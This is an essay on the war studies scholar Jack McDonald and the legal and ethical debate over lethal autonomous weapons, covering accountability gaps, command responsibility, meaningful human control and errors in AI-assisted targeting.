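# Jack McDonald and the debate over lethal autonomous weapons

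## McDonald's work and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Jack McDonald is a Senior Lecturer in War Studies at King's College London who writes about the law and ethics of war and how new technology affects them. Lethal autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners disagree about whether armed forces may use them and on what terms. McDonald has written little about autonomy itself, and most of his contribution to the dispute comes from his work on drones, on targeted killing (a state's deliberate killing of a person it has selected in advance) and on the difficulty of telling who in a war is a lawful target.

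Early in his time at King's College London, McDonald was a research associate and teaching fellow at the Centre for Science and Security Studies, which works on nuclear security, non-proliferation and emerging technology, according to Hurst Publishers' *Jack McDonald*. He was a lecturer by 2018, and a senior lecturer and the centre's director by July 2025. His King's staff profile, *Dr Jack McDonald*, now describes him as a former director. He co-leads a strand of research at the Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War.

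He has also done policy research for the United Nations Mine Action Service, the All Party Parliamentary Group on Drones (an informal group of British parliamentarians) and Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian casualties. He wrote *Drones and the European Union* (2018) for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The institute held three meetings in 2017 at which serving and former European military and intelligence officials discussed armed drones. Participants also worked through invented scenarios. In one, an EU-led intervention in North Africa, they had to decide who was responsible for the drones.

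### Writings

Seven works matter here:

- *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings* (2016), a book on the Obama administration's justifications for drone strikes and targeted killings.
- *Enemies Known and Unknown* (2017), a book on law, technology and strategy in the American war with al-Qaeda.
- *Drones and the European Union* (2018), on armed drones and on which state answers for a strike when allies act together.
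- "Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility" (2019), a handbook chapter that connects autonomous agents with the legal doctrine making commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish.
- An article in the journal *Defence Studies* (2021), on remote warfare and the legitimacy of the military capabilities behind it.
- *What is War For?* (2023), a book on how the material and social context of war helps to explain its changing character.
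- *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War* (2025), a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment on civilians who pass on military information by smartphone.

The 2019 chapter is the only work on his King's list that mentions autonomy in its title. It appears in the part of the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology* on autonomy, robotics and drones, next to a chapter by Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson on armed drones and autonomous weapons. McDonald's position cannot be inferred from the title, which indicates only the chapter's subject.

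Autonomy is marginal in McDonald's other work. The index of the 2017 book lists three pages on it under the entry for drones. The 2018 paper concerns aircraft that people fly remotely, and the 2025 chapter has one sentence on AI systems that identify targets. McDonald's public debate with the investigative journalist Chris Woods, carried by the War Studies podcast, was about a drone strike that had killed two British citizens. The 2021 article is about remote warfare. The University of Kent's *Is remote warfare more than just a 'buzzword'?* (2021) points out that some writers use the term as shorthand for drones, cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons, but McDonald's examples are mostly drones, special forces, and the bases and partnerships that support them. Applying his arguments to autonomous weapons therefore usually requires an inference, which may be a good one.

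There is some reason to think the two subjects developed together in his work. In the preface to his 2017 book, McDonald says that discussions with Guglielmo Verdirame and Rachel Kerr, during a research project on technological innovation and "non-obvious warfare", helped him sketch the book's framework. Kerr and Verdirame later edited the handbook (Routledge, 2019) with two colleagues, and Kerr's introduction to it has almost the same title as the project.

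In the same preface, McDonald writes that his main concern is the aftermath, once reality has given the ideal world "a bloody nose", and that he is not trying to advance a particular legal standard. The book describes how the United States interpreted the law and what followed when it acted on those interpretations, rather than offering a rule about which weapons are acceptable.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and targeting software

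An autonomous weapon is defined as one that, once active, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense has used much the same wording in its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed rule for when to fire could be enough.

The Super Aegis II, a South Korean gun turret, can detect and fire on moving targets without human intervention and can locate a person 2.2 kilometres away, according to Independent Catholic News. If the army that owns the turret requires an operator to approve each shot, the same hardware is no longer working as an autonomous weapon. This makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether anyone has used such a weapon to kill. James Dawes, in *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*, pointed to a United Nations report on the civil war in Libya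 as a possible first case. The report concerned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, and left it unclear whether the drone had killed anyone while choosing its own targets.

Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although the two often appear in the same headlines. The MQ-9 Reaper, which Britain, France, Italy and the United States were flying when McDonald wrote his Chatham House paper, has a crew that controls it from a distance. American pilots in Nevada fly aircraft over the Middle East through a satellite link at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. People watch the video, decide whether the person on the screen is a lawful target, and release the weapon. When a Royal Air Force Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a suspected terrorist, in Syria in 2015, people had chosen him as the target. McDonald notes that the decisions of dozens of personnel, if not hundreds, may contribute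 directly to the outcome of an air operation.

Software that recommends targets automates a different part of the process. It sorts through intelligence and proposes whom or what to attack. A person then accepts or rejects the proposal, and a separate weapon carries out the strike, so the software is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above. Israel's armed forces have used one such system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), to propose targets in Gaza for analysts to review. In *A digitized, efficient model of war*, Gavin Wilde (2025) sees the automation of targeting in recent wars, from Ukraine to Gaza, as the high point of decades of theorising about "information dominance".

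In an article about the American war with Iran, The Spectator Australia warned that enthusiasm for AI-enabled targeting may push people out of meaningful decision-making roles. If an analyst approves everything the software proposes, the system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon, even though its legal description stays the same.

Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in hitting it, come even closer to meeting the definition. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode studied their development since the 1980s. Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions* summarises their finding that in most existing models the system designates the target, but a human operator still authorises the strike. The system therefore performs only the first of the two acts in the definition.

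Regulating autonomous weapons by category requires deciding what counts as part of the weapon. Tony Gillespie, a former government defence technologist, argues in the Routledge handbook that a weapon's use cannot be separated from the system around it. But he adds that lawyers reviewing a new weapon need a clear boundary, because without one the review would never end. A reviewer who examines only the munition may miss the software that selects its target.

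### Control, accountability and distinction

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. Its exact content is disputed. A common starting point is the person's place in the weapon's decision cycle. In the scheme set out in *Command Responsibility* (2021), a person "in the loop" gives direct input, a person "on the loop" supervises, and a person "out of the loop" does neither. A Reaper's crew is in the loop, but so is an officer who has a few seconds to approve a target that software picked for reasons nobody can explain to her. The scheme is not much help in her case because it classifies her role without considering what she knows. The word "meaningful" is an attempt to include that knowledge in the requirement.

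The legal scholar Dustin Lewis makes a similar demand on legal grounds and extends it beyond autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI, including detention. He reads international law as presupposing that its legal agents are human beings. People should therefore be able to administer, understand and assess any AI tool that an armed force uses in war, and to attribute its conduct to someone.

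An accountability gap exists when a wrongful killing occurs and no person or state can fairly or practically be held to answer for it. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a military lorry and destroys it. The commander who activated the weapon had used it many times without trouble, the engineers had tested it but had not anticipated this situation, and no operator pulled a trigger. Rethinking SLIC says that the nearest person who might be liable may have only a remote connection to the harm. "Fairly" and "practically" describe separate failures. In the bus case, it may be unjust to punish anyone involved. In other cases, somebody is plainly to blame, but investigators cannot reach the site or the state will not release the records.

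In the Chatham House paper, McDonald discusses accountability gaps in strikes where allied states share intelligence, bases and aircraft. This problem does not depend on autonomy, so his remarks are not about autonomous weapons. A Reaper strike can have such gaps even though a pilot takes part.

Distinction is the rule in the law of war that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. To apply the rule, an attacker must establish that a particular person or object is a lawful target, which McDonald's profile calls an identification problem. McDonald's 2025 chapter suggests that a machine's ability to recognise what it sees is only part of this problem, though discussions of autonomous weapons often treat it as the whole problem.

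McDonald considers whether a civilian takes a direct part in the fighting when she photographs an armoured vehicle with her smartphone and, within seconds, sends the picture and its exact location to the opposing army. He finds problems with both a narrow and a broad answer. On the narrowest reading, which he associates with the International Committee of the Red Cross and the wider humanitarian community, she is liable to attack only if the enemy uses her information directly for a strike, and only during the second or so it takes to send. He objects that soldiers cannot know how the enemy will process the picture and could never time an attack to the press of a button, so in practice this reading protects even civilians who are directly helping with attacks. A broader reading would make far more people liable to attack. Researchers who work out the location of a military base from public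 images may give an attacker more useful information than one photograph of a tank, and it is hard to find a principle that covers the informant without also covering a huge range of people with internet access.

A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the rule exists to shield civilians, and that soldiers who cannot tell an informant from a bystander should hold their fire. That reply has force, but it leaves soldiers forbidden to act against a danger they face, and McDonald expects them to improvise unless their armies give them procedures and training. In his one sentence about AI, he says the problem will probably grow as such distinctions are coded into systems that identify targets. He does not take the point further, but it seems to follow that better sensors would not solve the informant's case. A camera might establish that she is holding a phone, and even that she has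 just sent a picture, but the programmer would still need a rule for how to classify her.

### The questions in dispute

The debate over autonomous weapons concerns three questions. The first is who answers for a wrongful killing. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that existing forms of criminal responsibility must evolve, since they assume human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that AI continues a long history of killing from further away, through artillery and strategic bombing, and leaves the moral structure of war fundamentally unchanged. The second question is what human control requires, namely whether a person has to approve every target and whether approval is worth anything without time and information. The third, on which states have held talks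 in Geneva since 2014, is the legal question of whether a treaty should ban autonomous weapons, regulate them, or ban some and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines three objections to autonomous weapons: that they create responsibility gaps, that they are incompatible with human dignity, and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. He finds that some of these objections fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and more established ones, and that the current problem with autonomous weapons is that they are unpredictable. If he is right, the case for a permanent ban weakens as engineers make the weapons more predictable. But people who object to letting a machine make the decision at all would have no reason to change their minds.

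## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

### The case that autonomy opens a gap

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons open an accountability gap is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's article "Killer Robots", published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007. Sparrow's premise is that a war is fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each death in it. He thinks attackers owe this even to their enemies, because an army that lets nobody answer for a death treats the dead person's life as worth very little. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow supposes that the aircraft had reasons for the attack and did not malfunction, and he asks who could justly be blamed.

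The programmers are to blame if they were careless, but if they warned the army that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow adds that a machine that learns from experience will do things its makers neither intended nor foresaw, and he compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their grown children do. It seems more reasonable to blame the officer who sent the weapon, since armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less an officer's orders determine what it attacks, and that at some point punishing the officer becomes unfair. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. He concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. Champagne and Tonkens (2013)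 describe his robot as independent enough for people to deny responsibility for what it does, but too unlike a person for blame to mean anything.

Few real weapons fit that description. A loitering munition that compares its camera image with a stored list of vehicle types has no reasons for what it does, and the argument about the officer is weaker when the machine only follows a rule that people wrote. Still, people may be unable to predict how the rule will work in an unfamiliar place. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, distinguishes "strong" autonomy from "emergent" autonomy, where the responsibility gap arises because nobody could foresee the robot's behaviour. Emergent autonomy is the more realistic worry for weapons like this munition.

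Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in two reports with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, *Losing Humanity* (2012) and *Mind the Gap* (2015). Its argument applies even to machines that do not act for reasons. War crimes generally require intent, which a machine lacks. Prosecutors could convict a commander who used the weapon intending to kill civilians, but would struggle to convict one who launched it in good faith. They could not rely on command responsibility, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Families who sued the army or the manufacturer would face immunity rules, the expense of a technical case and the difficulty of proving a defect.

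### Command responsibility in one strike

The law holds people responsible only for their own acts or those of their agents, as Saxon (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. Command responsibility covers commanders who did not order crimes but let them happen. In *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) apply its three elements to cyber weapons: a superior and a subordinate, the superior's knowledge of the crime, and the superior's failure to prevent or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander meets the knowledge element if he or she should have known of the crime.

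Suppose a colonel learns that a lorry carrying a rocket launcher is moving along a valley road. She orders her crew to launch a loitering munition, set to search ten kilometres of the road for up to ninety minutes and dive on the launcher if it finds it, without further human approval. Forty minutes later it finds a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, classifies the pipes as launch tubes, and kills a farmer and his three sons.

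If a sergeant under the colonel's command had been watching through a drone's camera, seen the pipes and the boys, and fired anyway, the doctrine would work as its drafters intended. If the colonel knew he had done this before and did nothing about it, a court could convict him for the killing and her for letting it happen.

Without the sergeant, it is hard to say who the subordinate is. Under the doctrine, control means the practical ability to give orders that people obey and to discipline those who do not. The colonel has more control over the munition than over any sergeant in that it cannot decide to ignore the limits she set, but less in that she may have no way to call it back. The greater difficulty is that the subordinate must have committed a crime, which the munition cannot do because it cannot intend anything. The launch crew are real subordinates, but they followed an order that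 looked lawful and did nothing criminal either.

Proving what a commander knew is a separate problem. If trials showed that the munition misidentified one vehicle in two hundred, a colonel who has read the report knows the error rate, but not that a crime is about to take place on this road. Commanders learn about a violent sergeant from complaints, rumours or his record, but a munition forms no plan that anyone could discover beforehand, and it may hit the lorry only seconds after classifying it. The colonel's position changes if she received a report that the same type of munition had destroyed a lorry full of pipes a week earlier. Prosecutors could therefore sometimes show that a commander had warning, but only where the army investigates its mistakes and tells commanders what it finds.

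Before the launch, she could have prevented the deaths by choosing a shorter stretch of road to search, deciding to wait for a clearer sighting or requiring a person to approve the attack. After the launch, she may have been unable to do anything more. Punishing the munition makes no sense. She can withdraw the type from service, preserve its data and report the fault, which would be useful engineering measures but would not amount to discipline.

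One option is to treat the strike as the colonel's own attack instead of looking for a subordinate. In an interview for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the law professor Chris Jenks says that people are making the question harder than it needs to be. He would start with the commander who directed the attack, as with artillery or a bomb, and ask whether using the weapon was reasonable in the circumstances. A real investigation would probably begin this way, but the approach helps a prosecutor less than it seems to, because the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and the colonel meant to hit a rocket launcher. If she was only careless, the most serious charge probably fails.

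### McDonald on how responsibility goes missing

This doctrine is the subject of McDonald's 2019 handbook chapter, "Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility". His 2021 article on remote warfare gives a general account of how responsibility goes missing. The article treats remote warfare as a set of problems about legitimacy, which resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. It groups them under four headings:

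- **Selective control** concerns how far a state can limit its part in a distant conflict, which kinds of help short of fighting are acceptable, and how the risks fall on local partners.
- **State agency** concerns ways of using force, or enabling others to use it, without directly breaking international rules. By supporting the Syrian Democratic Forces, outside states gained an army against Islamic State without deploying conventional forces of their own.
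- **Government agency** concerns ways around opposition at home. Britain's Parliament voted in August 2013 against bombing Syria, but the government could still fly drones there to collect intelligence for allies who were able to strike.
- **Responsibility** concerns who answers for what follows.

McDonald last considers the claim that states pass responsibility to others. Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli had written that states shift the burden of war onto "human or technological surrogates". McDonald allows that states may hope to shed responsibility this way, but says that in practice they "seek to create an image of non-responsibility". Outsiders can often see that a state is ultimately behind a militia's actions, even if the chain of events stays unclear. His examples are proxies and partner forces, but Krieg and Rickli's phrase includes technology, so his point may also apply to autonomous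 weapons. If it does, a government that blames its munition for the farmer's death is still just as responsible for it.

He also describes a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no single person seems to have caused it. Crews in different states can pass control of an armed drone between them in mid-flight. Each state then bears some responsibility, but each can argue that its share is too small to count. Outsiders may also be unable to connect an incident with any person or state. McDonald calls drone strikes the most observable and attributable form of remote warfare, but even for these he finds it hard to attribute responsibility to everyone directly involved, partly because outsiders cannot observe the data processing behind a strike.

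The 2018 Chatham House paper describes cases in which one state helps another with a strike. British and American forces worked closely together on the operation that killed Mohammed Emwazi, a British member of Islamic State, but British forces did not carry out the strike. This raises the question of how much the helping state would have to answer for if such a strike were unlawful. McDonald says that intelligence sharing makes it inherently difficult to determine which state is responsible for an individual strike. International law has rules on complicity, and the European Court of Human Rights has held European states responsible for assisting American renditions of terrorism suspects. Claimants in drone cases have had less success. Yemenis who had lost relatives brought a case in Germany, and in 2019 a court ordered the government to check whether American strikes that relied on Ramstein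 complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint in July 2025.

Investigations can fail even when a state admits a strike. Britain acknowledged killing Reyaad Khan, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee never saw the submissions to ministers and reported that it could not be sure it had the full facts. Airwars found that the coalition against Islamic State had a system biased against detecting and investigating credible reports of civilian casualties. The aircraft that assess strike damage are also needed for other operations, and where there are no troops on the ground, nobody may be able to reach the site.

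McDonald thinks armed forces spread decisions among so many people because they take great care over their own conduct, so he does not attribute all of this to bad faith. If he is right, some of the procedures that make a wrongful strike less likely also make it harder to say afterwards who was at fault. He recommends that states work together to identify accountability gaps, and that they explain publicly how they investigate mistakes and what resources they devote to investigations.

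### A new gap or a wider old one

In her introduction to the Routledge handbook, Rachel Kerr asks whether new military technologies cause new problems or exacerbate old ones. McDonald's evidence suggests that the accountability problem is an old one, since he finds gaps in strikes where people choose every target. Two changes to the valley strike suggest that military organisation creates some of these gaps but that machines contribute to them too.

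In one variation, the weapon is a Reaper whose pilot honestly mistakes the pipes for launch tubes. One ally supplied the sighting, another hosts the satellite link, and the coalition will not say whose aircraft fired. The farmer's widow does not know where to complain, although no machine chose the target. Her difficulty comes entirely from how the coalition is organised. In a second variation, a single state launches the autonomous munition, says so, and publishes the munition's data and the colonel's orders. Everyone knows what happened, but it may still be unfair to punish anyone for an error that nobody foresaw. Better organisation would not remove this gap, which is close to the one Sparrow described.

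The difficulty of holding someone responsible is not entirely unique to autonomous weapons. A Reaper pilot who kills the wrong person through an honest mistake has probably committed no war crime either, so ordinary warfare regularly fails the test that someone must be punishable for each mistaken death. Leveringhaus doubted that all the standard objections separate autonomous weapons from established ones, and the objection about responsibility is open to that doubt.

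Autonomy does, however, remove the last person with a duty to look at the target. *Foust's case for killer robots engaged*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of these weapons, examines the American policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy places responsibility on those who authorise, direct or operate a system, although they cannot know exactly what situations it will meet or how it will behave. ICRAC concedes that an officer who sends soldiers into a fight is in much the same position. But the soldiers are usually responsible themselves for not shooting civilians. An inquiry can ask a pilot what he saw, and whether a careful pilot would have noticed the boys. With the munition, it can only ask about earlier decisions by people who were not looking at the lorry. The loss of someone with a duty to look is new, but it is smaller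 than Sparrow's argument implies, because people still made the earlier decisions and can answer for them.

Autonomous weapons probably widen the older gaps as well. They add engineers, suppliers of training data and the lawyers who reviewed the design to the many people already involved, and they move more of the decision into data processing that outsiders cannot watch. A munition that kept a full record of what its sensors detected could narrow the gaps, since the record might be better evidence than a pilot's memory. But the state would own the record. In the Khan case, the parliamentary committee knew which documents it wanted and still did not get them.

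### Whether existing law is enough

Philosophers who deny that there is a gap tend to dispute Sparrow's claim about the officer. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says the argument assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and he rejects that assumption. The colonel did not choose the farmer's lorry, but she chose whether the munition flew, where and for how long, and the farmer would be alive if she had not launched it. This control makes her a candidate for responsibility. How much blame she deserves still depends on what she could have foreseen, which emergent autonomy makes uncertain.

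Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the whole chain of command. A military hierarchy already divides responsibility between decision makers at different levels and limits their freedom, so an autonomous weapon that works within it does not create a gap in responsibility. McDonald sees in much the same division of labour a problem of many hands, where so many people contribute that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The two views are compatible if the hierarchy assigns responsibility well on paper and badly in practice. An army that records who set the search area, who accepted the error rate and who approved the launch has done what Schulzke's argument requires, but McDonald is concerned with whether anyone outside the army can use those records.

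Champagne and Tonkens propose, more boldly, that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, by a kind of "blank check", even with no causal link to the harm apart from that agreement. A general would sign for the munition before anyone used it. This guarantees that someone is answerable and gives the general a strong reason to ask about the error rate. But it seems wrong to imprison somebody for a death she did nothing to bring about, so the blank check looks better suited to the lesser sanctions that armed forces have, such as dismissal or compensation, than to a criminal trial.

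Criminal lawyers have looked for doctrines that would hold the commander directly responsible. According to IEET, Jain relies partly on innocent agency, which applies when one person commits a crime by means of another who is not guilty of it. For example, someone who kills by sending a child to deliver a poisoned cake is guilty of murder, though the child is not. The doctrine would apply to a colonel who used the munition to kill the farmer on purpose, but not to one who was careless.

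The law may have to change to cover the careless commander. Jenks holds that the inquiry starts with the commander, but he and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that the current theory of command responsibility will need to shift. Legislators could, for example, make it a crime to use an autonomous weapon recklessly, so that prosecutors would not have to prove a subordinate's guilt or an intent to kill civilians. Courts would then have to decide what rate of error a reasonable commander may accept. Jenks raised this question in his interview and suggested that civilian experience with driverless cars might influence the answer.

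Recent work is similarly divided. Justice in Conflict's 2025 article calls for the forms of criminal responsibility to evolve, whereas *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* calls on commanders to reassert the responsibilities they already have. It warns that leaders may treat confidence scores and layers of procedure as "moral insulation" and come to experience a killing as technically authorised rather than as their own act. This resembles McDonald's image of non-responsibility, but it deceives the commander rather than the public. Reminding commanders of their duties seems a weak remedy for either deception unless someone outside the chain of command can check what they did.

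Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) starts from victims' right to a remedy, which includes a hearing before an independent and impartial body, help in ending the violence, and reparation. It argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because they divide up the decision-making process. Some of that remedy does not require a conviction. States are responsible in international law for the conduct of their armed forces, and a state could compensate the farmer's family without first proving which officer or engineer was at fault. The family would still need to know which state to ask. Monitoring groups can track reports of individual strikes, as McDonald notes, but they depend on governments to disclose whether they took part.

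## Human control and the ethics of killing

### Deciding who is a target

The munition that killed the farmer had misclassified an object as a weapon. Mistakes about people are harder to avoid, because fighters who live among civilians often look like them. McDonald's first two books are about how the American government decided whom it could kill and how it defended those decisions.

In the 2016 book, McDonald examines that defence under international law, the American constitution and the moral principles of war, and points out the different moral ideas behind competing readings of the law. The 2017 book began with a related puzzle. McDonald writes that critics and defenders of targeted killing were using the same data, the former to show that it was excessive and illegal and the latter to show that it was precise and legal. The data supported both sides, depending on how they defined their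 terms, so he asked who was defining them.

Government lawyers have much of the say in whom the armed forces may kill. American interpretations of sovereignty and international law, according to the publisher's summary of McDonald's book, "shape and constitute war itself". On this view, law makes some killing possible as well as limiting war, since a person becomes a lawful target only once somebody has decided that a war exists and that he belongs to the other side. When Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, refused to approve attacks on the Somali group al-Shabab, except on senior figures who also belonged to al-Qaeda, the armed forces could not strike the rest of its members, even though nothing about those members had changed.

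Lawyers also disagree about who belongs to an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts a person as a member only if he has a continuous combat role. In its view, somebody who buys or builds weapons away from any specific operation is still a civilian, and a farmer who fights at night regains his protection when he goes home. The Pentagon's law of war manual allows commanders to infer membership from less direct signs, such as using a group's private facilities or travelling along its clandestine routes. Two armies could use the same drones and software but kill different people because their lawyers disagree. McDonald reported in 2017 that the American interpretation also included no presumption that people were civilians in cases of doubt. The Pentagon revised its manual in 2023 and now instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available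 information indicates otherwise.

Even a perfect definition of a combatant leaves the problem of deciding who meets it. McDonald distinguishes between being a combatant and being identified as one. Writers on the ethics of war often say that a person is either a combatant or a civilian, and pay little attention to how anyone found out. This is fairly harmless when fighters wear uniforms. When they don't, an attacker has to rely on somebody's judgement, and McDonald finds little in the law and ethics of war about how good that judgement must be.

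The most controversial American cases were signature strikes, which killed people whose names the attackers did not know because their behaviour matched that of militants. The journalist Glenn Greenwald thought no rational person could defend them. McDonald is less shocked, because soldiers have nearly always killed strangers and ordinary military activity is itself a pattern of behaviour that identifies people as enemies. He worries about how heavily such strikes rely on inference. Analysts need a theory of what membership of the group looks like and then have to judge whether one person's activity fits it, and they can go wrong at either stage. His comparison with ordinary soldiers is weak in one respect, because soldiers wear uniforms so that others can recognise them, while a man who accepts a lift from a militant cousin has signalled nothing and cannot know that he fits the pattern.

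Phones may make accidental matches more common. In his work on informants, McDonald notes that Ukraine's government has built tools for reporting Russian forces into its general digital services platform. He argues that people will find it hard to stay neutral if they cannot use a government's other services without also getting a reporting function. An occupying army's software might count the app as evidence against somebody who had installed it to renew a driving licence.

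### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

The proportion of false matches depends heavily on how rare combatants are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are combatants, and a classifier, meaning software that sorts people into categories, correctly identifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 combatants and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians, or 495 people. Only about 16% of the 590 people it flags are lawful targets.

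A commander told that the software is 95% accurate could easily assume that 95% of the people on the list are combatants. Cutting the error rate for civilians from 5% to 1% would still leave 99 civilians on the list, slightly more than the number of combatants on it. But if 9,000 of the 10,000 people were enemy soldiers, as they might be near a front line, the original software would flag 8,550 soldiers and 50 civilians, and more than 99% of its flags would be correct. The reliability of its flags therefore depends on the war in which it is used, which fits McDonald's observation that what commanders need to know before they attack depends partly on the kind of enemy they are fighting.

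Before the software runs, the odds that a randomly chosen resident is a combatant are 1 to 99. The software flags 95% of combatants and 5% of civilians, so by Bayes' rule a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. A human approver who sees only the flag cannot raise the odds further. Whether she approves everyone flagged or rejects half of them on a hunch unrelated to the truth, about 16% of the people she approves are combatants.

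She might also have a separate source, such as a reliable witness, who is right about 90% of each group and whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If she follows the witness, she approves about 86 combatants and 50 civilians, so 63% of the people she approves are lawful targets. That is far better, but she still approves more than one civilian for every two combatants. A second officer who reads the same file would add much less, because he would probably repeat the same mistakes.

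In practice, analysts rarely screen a whole district. They usually screen people they already suspect, which improves the odds from the start. But if that suspicion comes from the phone records that the software also uses, the army is counting the same evidence twice.

### Where control sits

Many discussions of human control focus on the person nearest the weapon. McDonald calls the popular image of the drone pilot a distraction from more important questions about how organisations make decisions. Armed forces, for instance, mark out "kill boxes", blocks of space with rules about who may fire into them. If commanders have announced that a box contains no friendly troops, a pilot who sees a tank there can conclude that it is probably hostile. Other people have therefore done much of the work of identifying the target before the pilot fires.

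In his 2021 article on remote warfare, McDonald argues that communications technology lets political leaders direct the use of force at a distance much more closely than before. Senior officers in the Pentagon could watch live battlefield footage by the mid-1990s, and President Obama regularly helped authorise what would otherwise have been tactical decisions. Coalition states can use "red card" systems to keep their forces out of operations that their domestic rules do not allow. A rule based only on the operator's control would overlook other people who may have had more control.

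Close direction by senior leaders takes time, though. According to McDonald, the American process for approving a person as a permissible target took a median of 35.5 days. Leaders can give that much attention to a short list of people, but not to thousands.

McDonald divides a targeted killing into twelve elements, from the relevant law, through the standard for identifying somebody, to the final decisions that lead to the use of force. An autonomous weapon would take over the last few, including judging that a particular person is a target and deciding to strike him. People would still interpret the law and set the standard. They could control the general rule tightly without anyone controlling, or even knowing about, a particular death.

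McDonald discussed a related problem in "Blind Justice?" (2017), a chapter on attacks against computer networks. Without inside help, attackers cannot know how a network is arranged or what it does until they break in, so they cannot be certain beforehand that breaking in will do no harm. They may also not know where the system ends. People who release software that acts on its own have to answer for what it does. McDonald thinks these problems can be overcome, but not by directly applying an idea of distinction that comes from dealings between human beings. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon into an area she cannot see is in a similar position, because her control at launch is limited by her knowledge of what the weapon will meet.

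Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out an influential account of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. They call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and where they will use it. People should be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable. Roff and Moyes apply these requirements before, during and after a conflict, so they cover design and training as well as the attack itself.

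Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, objected in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate had neglected how armed forces make targeting decisions. In a planned air strike, people other than the pilot choose and check the target, estimate the harm to civilians and select the bomb. The pilot may release it over a set of coordinates without seeing what is there. Anyone who looked only at the pilot would have to conclude that air forces have long carried out strikes without meaningful human control. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among many people throughout the process.

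Roff and Moyes can accept much of this, since their account already includes earlier stages. Ekelhof better describes how air forces work, but a government could misuse her account to defend almost any weapon, because somebody always made a decision earlier. The classifier example suggests a minimum requirement that both accounts could include, which is that before the strike somebody must have information the software did not use and the power to stop the attack. McDonald gives a reason to doubt that operators have that power even now. He notes that if a drone pilot refuses to fire, another person can take over without significantly disrupting the operation.

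### Errors in Israeli targeting software

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of American-made AI models in Gaza and Lebanon. An Israeli intelligence officer who had used the targeting systems described mistakes he had seen. The files on several people contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students, but the system had flagged them as potential militants before the officer noticed the mistake. For some of them, the list was the only incriminating evidence.

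He also described a machine translation error. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube also means "payment". The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person who checked the translation did not catch the error at first, which could have put people who had been talking about money on a target list.

Both errors were in identification, and no weapon malfunctioned. The officer who looked at the flagged spreadsheet discovered that it was a school document. A person also checked the translation, but the error still went uncaught for a while. The Israeli military says that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate and that people review the targets, which is compatible with the officer's account. It is impossible to tell from his account how often such errors occurred, and it can't include any that nobody noticed.

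### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised one in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On this view, a machine should not decide to kill even a lawful target, because it cannot understand what it means to end a life. The decision should be left to a person, who can grasp how serious it is and choose not to kill. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile treats a human being as an object to process, and removes even the small chance that someone will show him mercy.

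One objection is that a soldier killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away gets no such consideration either. Heyns's supporters can answer that the gunner at least knows what she is firing at and can refuse, whereas people may never have thought about the particular person an autonomous weapon selects. That answer is stronger for weapons that hunt individual people than for those that shoot down missiles. It is weaker if, as in Ekelhof's example, the pilot knows only a set of coordinates.

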